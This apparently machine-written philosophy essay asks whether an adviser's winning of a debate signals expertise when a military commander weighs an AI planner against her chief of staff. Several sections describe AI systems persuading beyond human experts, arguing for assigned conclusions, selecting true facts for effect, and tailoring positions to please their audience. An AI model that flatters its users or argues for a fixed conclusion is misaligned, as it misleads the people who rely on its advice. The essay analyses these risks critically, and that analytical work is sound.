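# Dialectical Superiority as Evidence of Expertise in Military AI Advisers

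## A commander choosing between expert advisers

In the philosophy of expertise, a speaker has dialectical superiority in a dispute when she answers her rival's points and her rival leaves hers unanswered. Alvin Goldman suggested in *Experts* (2001) that a listener who knows too little to judge the dispute may still take this as a fallible sign that the speaker is the greater expert. Goldman had human experts in mind, but armed forces now use AI systems in their headquarters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that conversational AI can be more persuasive than human experts. Dialectical superiority may therefore be a weaker sign of expertise, or a sign of something different, when the adviser is an AI system.

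Suppose a corps commander has to get her force across a river. An AI planner recommends crossing in the north tonight, before the enemy's reserve can move. Her chief of staff, the officer who runs the headquarters, wants to wait two days and cross in the south, where the banks will carry heavy vehicles. She questions both advisers for an hour. The AI answers all of the chief of staff's objections, but he cannot answer two of the AI's, one about ammunition and one about how fast the enemy reserve can travel. She does not know whether the AI's answers are sound.

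Even a general with thirty years' service can be a novice in Goldman's sense. His novice either has no opinions in the domain or does not trust them enough to use them in deciding between the experts. He allows for degrees, and he assumes that lack of time, money or ability keeps the novice from becoming an expert before she must choose. Commanders often fit that description. Richards and Arrington (2026) write in *The Machine Staff* that military staffs exist because no commander can absorb all the intelligence, logistics and terrain data that bear on what is possible. Each part of the staff therefore handles some of the data and passes a judgement upward, which leaves the commander a novice about the data she has not seen.

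Goldman asks whether a novice like the commander can justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts over the other, and on what basis. He calls this the novice/two-expert problem. Another expert would have an easier time. Scientists judge a colleague by comparing his claims with their own views, or with the views of third parties they have already judged in the same way. Both methods start from opinions of one's own, which the novice lacks or distrusts. General trust in testimony does not help her either. The philosopher Tyler Burge holds that a person may accept what someone tells her unless she has stronger reasons not to. That gives the commander a reason to believe both the AI and the chief of staff, but their plans are incompatible.

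The commander's choice depends on what she counts as expertise. For Goldman, an expert has a large number of true beliefs about a domain, far more than most people have, and the skill to apply them to new questions. He separates a field's primary questions (will the northern crossing succeed?) from its secondary ones (what evidence and arguments exist, and what do leading people in the field make of them?). Someone who has mastered only the secondary questions is an expert in a weak sense and can be largely wrong on the primary ones. A language model trained on doctrine and campaign history might be an expert of that weak kind, able to produce every known argument for a night crossing but wrong about whether one would succeed at this river.

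Philosophers also disagree over whether an AI can be an expert at all. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, answer a similar objection by arguing that an AI may be a source of authority and trust whether or not it counts as an expert. The commander can leave this question open, because what she needs to know is which recommendation is more likely to be right.

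### What she can check

The commander can verify some of what the advisers tell her. Goldman calls a statement exoteric if it lies outside the experts' special domain, so that the novice may be able to find out, now or later, whether it is true. It is esoteric if it belongs to that domain and the novice cannot find out. When the chief of staff says that two bridging companies are a day's march from the southern site, the commander can check with one call. The AI's forecast that the enemy reserve needs thirty hours to reach the northern bank is esoteric. It rests on road capacities, a terrain model and a reading of the enemy's habits. She understands the forecast but has no means of assessing it. She could not even understand some other esoteric claims, because they use technical vocabulary she never learned.

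The line between the two moves with time. Goldman's example is an eclipse forecast for Santa Fe in 2130. In 2000 ordinary people could only guess whether the eclipse would happen, but on the day itself anyone in the street will be able to see. The thirty-hour forecast looks like a claim of this sort, but unlike the eclipse forecast, whether it gets tested depends on what the commander does. If she crosses in the north, she will soon find out how fast the reserve moves. If she waits and crosses in the south, the enemy may send the reserve somewhere else, and she will never learn what would have happened in the north.

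An argument can give the commander a justified belief in two ways. In direct argumentative justification, she believes the conclusion because she gains good grounds for the premises and for thinking that they support it. In the river case, most of the premises are esoteric, and so is the step from premises to conclusion. The AI will claim that its evidence strongly supports the northern plan, the chief of staff will dispute this, and she cannot judge who is right.

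In indirect argumentative justification, the commander watches the two advisers argue, infers from their performance that one has more expertise, and then infers that this adviser's conclusion is probably correct. Goldman treats the first inference as an inference to the best explanation, in which superior knowledge explains the superior performance. The commander acquires reasons to think that the adviser has good reasons for the plan, without ever acquiring those reasons herself. Her justification depends on superior knowledge being the best explanation, and Goldman specified that by dialectical superiority he did not mean mere debating skill.

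### The general staff and the orators

The worry that someone can perform well without knowledge is much older than Goldman, who traces his problem to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Plato's *Gorgias* extends the problem to military advice. Socrates asks the orator Gorgias on what matters a city would want a rhetorician's advice, and rules out the appointment of doctors and shipbuilders. He also rules out the choice of generals, manoeuvres against the enemy and military occupation, since there it is "the general staff who will then advise us, and not the rhetoricians" (W.R.M. Lamb's 1925 translation).

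Gorgias answers that Athens owed its arsenals, walls and harbours to the advice of Themistocles and, in part, Pericles, not to its craftsmen. On such matters, he says, it is the orators who "give the advice and get resolutions carried". Plato then has him boast that an orator competing against a physician before the Assembly for the post of physician could win it if he wished, and would beat a member of any other profession too.

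Socrates is talking about who should advise on war and Gorgias about who wins the vote, so they hardly contradict each other. Gorgias's examples also fall short of his boast. Themistocles and Pericles both commanded Athenian forces, which makes them poor examples of eloquence without knowledge. In his story of persuading patients to accept surgery they had refused, Gorgias was using rhetoric to support the doctor's judgement. A little later he makes a damaging admission, agreeing with Socrates that the orator is more persuasive than the doctor only before people who are ignorant of medicine. In Plato's argument, it follows that an ignorant speaker will persuade an ignorant audience better than an expert will.

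Gorgias sells persuasiveness, the power to move an audience's belief or choice. Goldman's criterion is whether an adviser has answered the rival's points, and an orator might win over the Assembly without answering the physician. A commander listening to a fluent adviser, with an hour to decide, may find the two harder to tell apart than they are on paper.

### Planning systems in service

Three systems give an idea of how close the river case is to reality. NATO's Maven Smart System connects the alliance's command and control systems and can run AI models from different makers, including France's Mistral AI and the American company Meta. It reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to a notice that NATO (2026) published on 12 August. In the exercise Steadfast Deterrence that year, it automated the scripting of events and the opposing force's responses. Vice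 Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of NATO's Joint Force Command Norfolk, told Janes in March 2026: "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us."

The Pentagon's Agent Network comes closer to advice. The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, unveiled it on 25 June 2026, as the trade news site MeriTalk reported. The department's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The agents do not select or strike targets on their own.

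ChatGPT Mil, a military version of OpenAI's chatbot, became available on 31 August on GenAI.mil, the Department of War's generative AI platform. The department intends the chatbot for document-heavy unclassified work, including planning and logistics. Fortune (2026) reported that GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users by then, in a workforce of about 3 million.

None of the three announcements mentions a system that defends its own option against an officer's objections. The river case adds this, but it is a small extension, since ChatGPT Mil is built around chat and an officer who dislikes its plan can say so and read the reply. In *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026), the strategic theorist M.L.R. Smith points out that the ability to produce plausible courses of action may cease to distinguish people with strategic expertise from people with access to a capable AI. If so,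 the commander can learn little about an adviser's expertise from how plausible a plan looks, and she needs other evidence.

### Five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five sources that a novice might draw on:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- the agreement of other experts with one side or the other
- appraisals by people qualified to judge experts, including formal credentials
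- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

*Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) points out that he gave no rule for combining them and that he assumed a competent and unbiased novice. The list is still useful, because the commander probably has some evidence about her chief of staff under every heading. She has much less about a new AI planner.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best source of evidence. A novice who can't judge an expert's claims when they are made can check them later and count how often the expert was right. But according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, a January 2026 strategy memo requires the Pentagon to deploy the latest frontier models within 30 days of their public release. A month-old model has not been used in any campaign, and a newer model is likely to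 replace it before it builds a record of any length. Trials can provide some of the missing evidence. In a two-week trial at Nellis Air Force Base, an AI's courses of action received high marks. Human advisers also have limited track records. Few chiefs of staff have planned several opposed river crossings, and nobody carried out the plans their commanders rejected.

The credentials these systems hold concern data security, not the quality of their advice. NATO's Security Accreditation Board cleared Maven for the alliance's classified network, and ChatGPT Mil is accredited to handle controlled unclassified information. A staff officer's credentials, by contrast, come from instructors and boards who have looked at his planning. The rigorous testing and operational evaluation promised in the Agent Network release could in time produce a similar appraisal of an AI system's planning.

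Agreement looks like the easy one, since an AI can supply as many concurring opinions as anyone wants. Goldman has a short proof that many of them may be worthless. It uses the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false; a ratio of 1 means that the evidence shows nothing. Let H be the claim that a plan is sound, and let X and Y stand for endorsements of H by two advisers. Then

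P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not-H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not-H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H)]

The last bracket is what the second adviser adds. If Y always follows X, both probabilities in the bracket are 1, so it equals 1. It also equals 1 if Y follows X only 80 per cent of the time, or 40, as long as Y does so equally often whether the plan is sound or unsound.

Suppose an AI endorses 80 per cent of sound plans and 40 per cent of unsound ones, a likelihood ratio of 2. If a plan has an even chance of being sound, the AI's endorsement raises that probability to two thirds. Endorsement by a second, equally accurate adviser whose errors are independent of the first's would raise the ratio to 4 and the probability to 80 per cent. Endorsements from any number of copies of the same AI, working from the same data and making the same mistakes, would leave the probability at two thirds.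 GenAI.mil also offers Google's Gemini and a version of Grok, so a staff can consult another company's model. How much that adds depends on how often the second model would catch the first one's errors, which the staff cannot tell from the models' agreement on a given plan.

The advisers' interests give the commander reasons both for and against trusting the AI. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, observes that an AI works free of social and economic pressures, which might make it the more disinterested adviser. But the companies behind it do face such pressures. OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, hold defence contracts worth up to $200 million each. It is harder to find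 out what the developers rewarded in training. The commander can guess that her chief of staff favours the southern plan because he drew it up. If an AI's training taught it to win approval, its bias would lean towards whatever she was already inclined to accept, and she would have trouble noticing.

That leaves the arguments, and the AI will answer any objection, at any hour and at any length. Lange adds that AI systems lack the signs of failure that people use to catch out human experts, such as hesitation and self-doubt. Part of that complaint is about systems that give a verdict without reasons, so it applies less to a language model, which does give reasons. But the point about hesitation still matters, because a chief of staff who is out of his depth may falter, and the commander has spent a career learning to notice when officers do. With little evidence from the other sources, she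 will rely most on the arguments, where the AI is strongest.

### Who argues back

How much the commander can learn from the arguments depends on who, if anyone, is on the other side. In the river case, an AI argues against human staff. The two advisers may differ in knowledge and almost certainly differ in how well they argue. If the chief of staff has no answer on ammunition, he may be wrong, but he may also be tired or need twenty minutes with the supply officer. Lange proposes that a user should withhold deference from an AI when a comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees with it. To apply this rule, the commander must already know that the two are comparably reliable, and she still has to choose a crossing afterward.

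She could instead have a second AI of equal ability argue for the southern plan. A difference in skill could then no longer explain a lopsided exchange. But if the two AIs are copies, a difference in expertise could not explain it either, and Goldman's listener was trying to infer relative expertise. An exchange between copies could indicate at most that one plan is easier to defend. The second copy's objections might still be very useful to her, although its agreement would have been of no use.

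In the remaining arrangement, an AI advises alone. Existing systems, which put options on a screen seconds after the data arrive, most resemble this arrangement. Dialectical superiority is a comparison between rivals, so an adviser without a rival cannot have it. Burge's principle also applies again because no second adviser contradicts the AI, so the commander has some default reason to accept what she reads. She can still question the AI herself, but her objections will be a novice's, and an AI that answers all of them has not had to answer the ones her chief of staff would have raised.

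## The view that winning the exchange shows expertise

Goldman proposed his criterion partly in reply to the philosopher John Hardwig, who held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. As *Expert Authority And Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) summarises his argument, a layperson who asks other experts whom to trust only lengthens the chain of dependence, and one who criticises an expert must then rely uncritically on the reply. Hardwig made an exception for experts who are lying or have a stake in the outcome, but otherwise he saw no alternative to deference. A commander who questioned an AI on her own and objected that the northern bank is too soft for tanks would likewise have to take its answer on trust.

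A novice has more evidence to judge by when she can hear a second expert. Goldman imagines two experts, E1 and E2, arguing in front of her. Whenever E2 offers evidence for her conclusion, E1 presents "an ostensible rebuttal or defeater of that evidence" (a defeater is a consideration that would make the evidence lose its force). E2 never rebuts E1's evidence. The novice cannot tell whether E1's rebuttals are true, or how strongly the unanswered evidence supports E1's conclusion. But E1 is doing better in what Goldman calls "formal" dialectical terms, and he suggests that the novice may reasonably take this as a sign that E1 has more expertise on the question.

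The word "ostensible" keeps the demand on the novice low. Suppose the AI replies to the worry about the soft bank by saying that engineers can lay metal trackway over the last 300 metres. Although the commander does not know whether the trackway would hold, she knows that the reply addresses the softness of the bank, and she can see that the chief of staff has no answer. Goldman assumes that she at least understands the evidence the experts cite. A novice who cannot follow it at all, whom he calls an ignoramus, could not make even these judgments.

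### From the performance to the expertise

The commander first has to explain why one side did so badly in the exchange. Goldman's explanation is that the winner has better information, a better way of handling it, or both. The AI may have better road data than the chief of staff, or it may have drawn more from the same data.

Goldman says little about why this should be the best explanation, but there is a good case for it. E2 chooses which points E1 has to answer, and presumably picks the ones that do E1 the most damage. Someone with patchy knowledge might be able to answer the first point or two, but probably not the tenth. E2 may also recognise a false rebuttal when the novice can't. If she has every reason to expose a bad answer but lets E1's answer stand, that is some evidence that she could find nothing wrong with it.

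The winner need not even be the person who has the knowledge. In *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, Thomas Grundmann describes Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a friend, Andrew, who is a world-famous mathematician and immediately answers any question Max asks. On Grundmann's definition, Max is not an expert because he cannot reason from the mathematical evidence himself. Yet anyone who heard Max argue with an amateur while Andrew helped him by telephone would do well to side with Max. An AI planner that only passed on what good military engineers have written would be in a similar position, and its win would still give the commander some reason to side with it.

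Goldman calls winning the exchange a non-conclusive sign of expertise. He would be satisfied if it justified the novice in giving one expert more credence than the other, without accepting either view outright. A quick, smooth reply may also suggest that an expert already knew her rival's points and had prepared answers. Goldman thinks this evidence is far more tenuous, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound polished without having the knowledge. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning about relying on demeanour where people pay highly for it. With an AI, the commander should ignore speed, because a language model can produce a wrong answer as quickly as a right one. Reading a transcript would remove the timing but still show her which points went unanswered.

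### From the expertise to the plan

Knowing who has more expertise helps the commander only if it helps her decide where to cross. Goldman must therefore also infer that the adviser with more expertise is more likely to have reached a true conclusion. This is an ordinary appeal to expert opinion, and *Expert Authority And Ad Verecundiam Arguments* sets out the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton's scheme for such appeals. In this scheme, a claim is plausibly true if the speaker has expertise in some field, the speaker puts the claim forward as known, and the claim belongs to that field. Winning the exchange supports the first premise but does little to support the other two. An adviser could win every point about soil and road speeds when the success of the crossing depends on whether the enemy's commander loses his nerve, which is a different subject.

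The premise that the speaker puts the claim forward as known also assumes that the expert sincerely asserts what her expertise reveals. Suppose an engineer knows that the northern bank will flood by morning but wants the army to cross there anyway. She can defend the northern plan far better than someone who has never studied the river, because she knows which objections to expect and which facts to leave out. The commander could correctly infer from her defense that she is the greater expert, but would be wrong to infer that the plan is sound.

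Goldman says a hearer needs to find out whether an expert is speaking sincerely, as well as whether the expert has the ability and opportunity to know the truth. He adds that a reason to lie seriously compromises a speaker's credibility. But he discusses lying under interests and biases, which he counts as a separate source of evidence. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, makes sincerity part of the definition of a trustworthy expert, who must have expertise that qualifies her to assess a claim and must testify to it for epistemic reasons, meaning reasons that bear on whether it is true.

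Honesty is not quite enough either, because, as Grundmann points out, a real expert's view on a particular question may come from bias or a vested interest rather than her expertise. The chief of staff may sincerely believe in the southern crossing because he spent a week planning it. A version of the assumption can apply to an AI even if it has no beliefs, since what matters is whether its recommendation depends on what its information supports. If someone has instructed the AI to defend the northern plan, it would have recommended that plan whatever the information showed, even if all its rebuttals are accurate.

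Another gap is that a win may reveal expertise only in Goldman's weak sense, because an exchange mostly displays knowledge of the existing evidence and arguments. An adviser can have that knowledge and still be wrong about the crossing.

### How much a win is worth

In *Conflicting Experts and Dialectical Performance* (2005), the philosopher David Matheson discusses heuristics, or rules of thumb, that laypeople can use to decide between experts who disagree. The natural way to judge a heuristic is by how often it gives the right answer. By that standard, the commander needs to know only how often the winner of such an exchange turns out to be right. She does not have to establish that superior knowledge explains this particular win.

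Probability theory can turn that frequency into a degree of belief. Goldman applied likelihood ratios to agreement among experts and not to debate, but the same method works here. Suppose that exactly one of the two plans would succeed, and that in disputes like this one the adviser who is right wins 70 per cent of exchanges and the adviser who is wrong wins 30 per cent. Let N be the claim that the northern plan is the right one, and W the event that the AI, which favours it, wins the exchange. Then

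P(W | N) / P(W | not-N) = 0.70 / 0.30 ≈ 2.33

Under Bayes' theorem, the commander multiplies her prior odds by this ratio. If she began with no preference, her odds rise from 1 to 1 to 2.33 to 1, a probability of 70 per cent. If other evidence had already persuaded her that the northern plan had only a 30 per cent chance of being right, the same win would bring her to 50 per cent, and she would still not know where to cross.

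The figure of 70 per cent is invented, but it could arise from the two steps as follows. Suppose that the greater expert wins nine exchanges in ten and recommends the right plan three times in four, and that the commander does not know beforehand which adviser is the greater expert. Suppose too that expertise affects who wins, but that being right has no further effect. The adviser who recommends the right plan can then win in two ways. She may be the greater expert and win, which has a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, or she may be the lesser expert and win, which has a probability of 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. The total is 0.70.

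If the greater expert goes on winning nine exchanges in ten, but the link between expertise and the recommendation changes, the value of a win changes a great deal:

| How often the greater expert's plan is right | Likelihood ratio of a win | Chance that the winner's plan is right, from an even prior |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.56 | 82% |
| 75% | 2.33 | 70% |
| 60% | 1.38 | 58% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
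| 25% | 0.43 | 30% |

At 50 per cent, the greater expert might be arguing for whichever plan somebody assigned her. At 25 per cent, she is usually arguing against what she knows, like the engineer with the flooding bank, and the commander would do better to choose the loser's plan. The commander could hear the same exchange in every row, so she can't tell from it which row applies and has to learn about sincerity and bias from another source.

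The calculation also assumed that one of the plans would work. Suppose instead that the commander gives each plan a 40 per cent chance of being the right one and allows a 20 per cent chance that both would fail. If both would fail, either adviser is equally likely to win. A win for the AI then raises the northern plan to 56 per cent and lowers the southern plan to 24 per cent, but the chance that both would fail stays at 20 per cent, so the better of two advisers may still be a bad one. Grundmann similarly observes of definitions of expertise that someone slightly more competent than an extremely incompetent majority could still be wrong more often than right.

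### Whether a novice can tell who won

All of this arithmetic depends on the commander being able to recognise a win. Levy argues that novices would need genuine expertise to apply any of Goldman's criteria as Goldman intended. He thinks dialectical superiority can expose people who barely know the issue or argue badly, but is of little use when both sides can produce rebuttals that convince a layperson. He suspects that the public dispute over climate change has lasted partly because both sides appear to offer good arguments and replies. To judge whether the replies are in fact good, a novice would have to understand the issue.

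Levy compares the novice to an epistemic trespasser, an expert who settles questions in somebody else's field by relying on her own assessment. A specialist in the evolution of viruses, for instance, typically lacks the competence to judge whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs. Levy reasons that if experts are unreliable outside their own field, novices who adjudicate between experts will be at least as unreliable. A novice who realises that she reached her verdict this way therefore has a reason to distrust it.

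Grundmann uses a dilemma to reach much the same conclusion, doubting that dialectical competence has "any substantial weight". Laypeople can observe how many objections someone raises, how many she answers and how fast, but a quack might match or beat a competent expert on these measures. If laypeople counted only good objections and correct answers, the measure would be reliable, but they would probably need to be experts to use it.

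On Goldman's formal reading, a novice can apply the test because she only has to tell whether an adviser offered a rebuttal, not whether the rebuttal is correct. Whether the test is reliable depends on how often right and wrong advisers win. Grundmann's example of a quack shows that a wrong adviser can win, but Goldman had already conceded this by calling the sign non-conclusive. The sign would be worthless only if wrong advisers won as often as right ones, and Grundmann's example does not show that they do.

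On the formal reading, the novice still has some judging to do, because unanswered points differ in importance. If the chief of staff had no answer about ammunition because the guns would never need the extra shells, his silence doesn't weaken his plan. In Goldman's example, E1 is ahead however the novice weighs the points, because E1 has answered everything and E2 nothing. The same is true in the river case, where the AI answered every objection and the chief of staff left two unanswered. But if the AI had failed to answer even one, the commander would have had to decide whether that point mattered more than the other two, and she may not know enough to do so.

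She may also score the replies unfairly. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo draw on a 2020 review in which Hugo Mercier argues that people accept a message more readily if it fits what they already believe, although strong arguments can also bring them to accept challenging conclusions. If novices treat expert arguments this way, a commander who already leans towards the north may accept a weak reply from the AI as an answer and hold the chief of staff to a higher standard. She could reduce the problem by giving the transcript, with the advisers' names removed, to an officer who has no stake in either plan.

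There are two other reasons to think Levy's objection is weaker in a headquarters than in public life. He concedes in a footnote that choosing between competing answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out from scratch, because the adjudicator can build on whatever the experts agree about. The AI and the chief of staff may agree on where the enemy reserve is and which roads are open, and disagree only about how fast the reserve can move at night. A general with thirty years' service may know something about that, though she would then be partly judging the argument itself. Levy is also mainly concerned with persistent disputes, which easy tests have already failed to settle. He says of track records that if they were useful in such a dispute, people would usually have used them by now. The argument over the river began only an hour ago, so nobody has yet used such tests to rule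 out an adviser who simply doesn't know the answer.

Some philosophers are more confident in laypeople than Levy is. Elizabeth Anderson, whose work Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo discuss, argues that anyone with internet access and basic research skills can work out whom to believe about climate change. One of the signs she recommends looking for is "dialogic irrationality", which is roughly repeating a refuted claim without ever responding to the refutation. This is close to Goldman's criterion, applied to the loser of the exchange. Brewer, according to *Expert Authority And Ad Verecundiam Arguments*, thinks that even a layperson can catch an expert who contradicts himself or confuses causing something with failing to prevent it. If the AI estimates in one reply that the reserve needs thirty hours to reach the river and in another that it needs twenty, the commander can notice the contradiction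 without knowing which figure is right. Such a test can disqualify an adviser, but it does much less to show that an adviser who passes is an expert.

Much of the case for lay judgement, however, does not depend on who won the argument. Grundmann believes that laypeople can identify experts by asking whether a properly functioning scientific community has selected them and then looking for agreement among its members. Thomas and Buckmaster (2013), in *Expertise and public policy*, a guide for Australia's parliament, argue that non-experts can use everyday social judgement to decide whom to believe when they cannot judge what to believe. They recommend looking at arguments, credibility, numbers, interests and track records together, since each is weak alone. The Bayesian model supports combining evidence in this way, so long as the pieces of evidence are independent given the truth about the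 plan. A win with a likelihood ratio of 2.33, plus an endorsement from an independent adviser with a ratio of 2, would take the commander from an even prior to 82 per cent.

Levy accepts that Goldman's criteria are appropriate and that people already use them, but he denies that they can create well-founded trust where there was none. He says people use them to extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones. The commander does the same. The chief of staff's silence impresses her because she trusts him to have found any flaw in the AI's answer. If he had joined her headquarters that morning and she had no idea whether he was any good, she would learn much less about the AI from his silence.

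## The view that the sign fails when arguing skill is trained separately

Even the commander's trusted chief of staff may fail to challenge a bad answer, because finding a flaw in a plan doesn't require the same skill as finding it within a minute, aloud, while the AI moves on to its next point. Goldman's criterion works where people who argue well usually do so because they know more. A critic can accept that this was true of the experts Goldman had in mind but deny that it is true of an AI adviser whose makers developed its skill in argument separately from its knowledge of war.

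### Performance for hire

Courts faced this problem long before language models existed. In the *Yale Law Journal* in 1998, Brewer asked how judges and jurors without scientific training could form justified beliefs from the testimony of scientists who contradict each other. He considered four methods, which Dillon (2018) sets out in *Expertise on Trial*. The listeners could second-guess the science themselves, which Brewer thought obviously unsatisfactory. They could look for lapses of reason such as self-contradiction, but a layperson would notice only a small share of these. They could compare credentials, but opposing experts often have equally good ones. Finally, they could judge by demeanour, but Brewer saw no reason to think that a persuasive manner has "any particular connection" to whether the testimony is well founded.

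Brewer concluded that none of the four could support a justified verdict. His standard is higher than the commander's, since he held that a court acts illegitimately if it settles scientific facts by an unreliable method, even when it gets them right. She has to choose a crossing tonight, so a method slightly better than a coin toss would help her. His warning that people pay for demeanour should worry her more. Goldman notes that this trade flourished in the days of the sophists and still does in adversarial courts.

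Gross (1991), in *Expert Evidence*, reports that experts testified in 86 per cent of the 529 Californian civil jury trials he examined, and that the lawyers who hired them could usually choose from a large pool. In a 1967 survey in the Los Angeles area, more than three-quarters of the lawyers who replied said that something other than medical expertise, usually an impressive courtroom manner, often decided which witness they picked. One lawyer Gross quotes liked his experts to be about fifty, with some grey in their hair, a tweedy jacket and a pipe. Once lawyers select for manner, most witnesses who testify will have it, and a jury can no longer use it to identify the better scientist.

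Gross adds that lawyers seldom need a witness who will lie, because they can usually find one who sincerely holds the helpful opinion. The jury may then hear an honest and knowledgeable expert who is in court only because of her conclusion. A headquarters could accidentally select an AI planner's advice in the same way. If an officer who prefers the north runs the planner ten times and forwards the one run that recommends a northern crossing, nobody will have told the AI to favour the north, but the recommendation the commander reads will mainly reflect the officer's preference.

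### An answer to everything

Brewer's complaint is about manner, which Goldman already thought a tenuous sign of expertise. Wearing a tweedy jacket does not enable someone to answer a question about ammunition. The critic therefore has to show that an adviser can also produce the answers without the expertise.

A language model that replies to whatever its user types will always have an ostensible rebuttal, so it automatically meets half of Goldman's test. If the chief of staff says that another division has the trackway needed for the soft bank, the AI proposes timber, or a site 400 metres upstream. The commander would have received a reply like this however little the AI knew about the river.

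The other half requires the chief of staff to leave the AI's points unanswered, which depends on him. But the AI can raise more points in an hour than he has time to answer. Volume also matters to persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI's lead over elite human debaters closed only when the researchers limited its output to human levels.

This undermines the first step of the inference, from the win to superior knowledge. The commander knows before the exchange starts that the AI can argue well enough to win. The AI may also be well informed about river crossings, but she needs a reason other than the win to think so.

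### A conclusion fixed in advance

The second step, from the adviser's expertise to the truth of her conclusion, fails if something other than her expertise determined the conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, illustrated this in *The Bottom Line* (2007). Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one contains a diamond. Various signs, such as a blue stamp, make a given box more or less likely to contain it. A "clever arguer" offers his services to both owners, and the owner of box B bids higher. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B, leaving out those that favour A.

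Yudkowsky points out that the arguer settled how his conclusion relates to the diamond's location when he wrote the bottom line. In some proportion of the cases where he writes "box B", the diamond is in box A, and nothing he adds above that line can change the proportion. His conclusion is evidence of who paid more. Yudkowsky contrasts him with a curious inquirer, who first lists the signs on both boxes and then writes down an 85 per cent probability for box B. She would have written a different number if the signs had been different, so her conclusion is evidence about where the diamond is.

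An AI planner resembles the inquirer if it compared the two crossings before recommending one, but a few lines of instructions can turn it into a clever arguer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used such instructions in a consultancy, an experiment in which one AI argues for an assigned answer and a judge questions it. The instructions gave the AI two opposing statements, assigned it one, and told it to persuade the judge that this statement was correct. An officer could write similar instructions about a river crossing, and the commander would not see them in the AI's answers.

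When people trust what others say, they ordinarily assume that the speaker mainly aims to inform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* lists this purpose, along with a norm of truthfulness, among the conditions of the simple case. An adviser with another aim may know the truth and argue for something else, as the engineer with the flooding bank did. Training that rewards approval could give an AI such an aim without anybody intending it.

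Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether models argue for what their audience would like to hear. They asked four language models about moral dilemmas and other contested questions, putting each question five times and then rewording it, and treated a stable answer as the model's belief. They then described a judge who would probably disagree with the model and let it choose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge. The questions had no agreed right answers and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the result shows only that such systems can pick a position to fit the audience. That is still a problem for a commander who has revealed that she prefers the north, because an adviser could argue for it to suit her.

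Another result from Carro and colleagues gives Goldman some support. The models persuaded more often when they defended positions they had said they believed, so conviction and success were still somewhat linked. But when another model compared the arguments in pairs, it rated those that went against the arguing model's stated belief as better, especially in clarity and relevance. A reader who judged by those qualities would have leaned slightly towards the position the arguing model did not hold.

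### True statements, chosen for effect

Requiring the AI to state only facts would not be enough to protect the commander, as Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) explains. In its example, someone has a coin that favours either heads or tails by two to one, with each bias equally likely beforehand. He flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention.

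The arithmetic supports his claim. If the speaker picked the three flips before looking at them, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, bringing them to 8 to 1, a probability of 89 per cent. If he reports every head he sees, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is only 6 per cent. Suppose instead that he wants his listener to believe the coin favours heads, and reports exactly three heads whenever he has at least that many. A coin that favours heads produces at least three 99.7 per cent of the time, and one that favours tails does so 70 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.42, and the probability is 59 per cent.

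If this last speaker had flipped the coin a hundred times instead of ten, he would almost certainly have found three heads with either coin, and his report would leave the listener at 50 per cent. Finding supporting evidence means less when the arguer has more material to search. A chief of staff arguing from memory has perhaps the equivalent of ten flips to choose from, while a model trained on doctrine and campaign histories has many more. The model can cite real crossings that succeeded at night and others that failed because a commander waited.

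The best defence of the sign against this argument comes from the blogger dkl9 in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (2023). dkl9 argues that for many false claims, a clever arguer "with ordinary resources" cannot make a convincing case, so a convincing case is still some evidence, even from someone hired to make it. That seems right about barristers and staff officers. To apply the argument to AI, the critic has to show that an AI has enough resources to make a convincing case for a bad plan nearly as often as for a good one.

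### The value of a win and of a loss

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes being persuaded by skilled arguers. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. Then he found the rebuttals obviously correct, and the rebuttals to the rebuttals too. He went on to read other cranks who were almost as gifted. Their theories all seemed practically proven but contradicted one another, so he concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history. He decided to accept what professors of archaeology say and stop weighing the arguments. Alexander calls this the correct Bayesian response. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, a convincing argument is no evidence, and the listener should keep the probability she started with.

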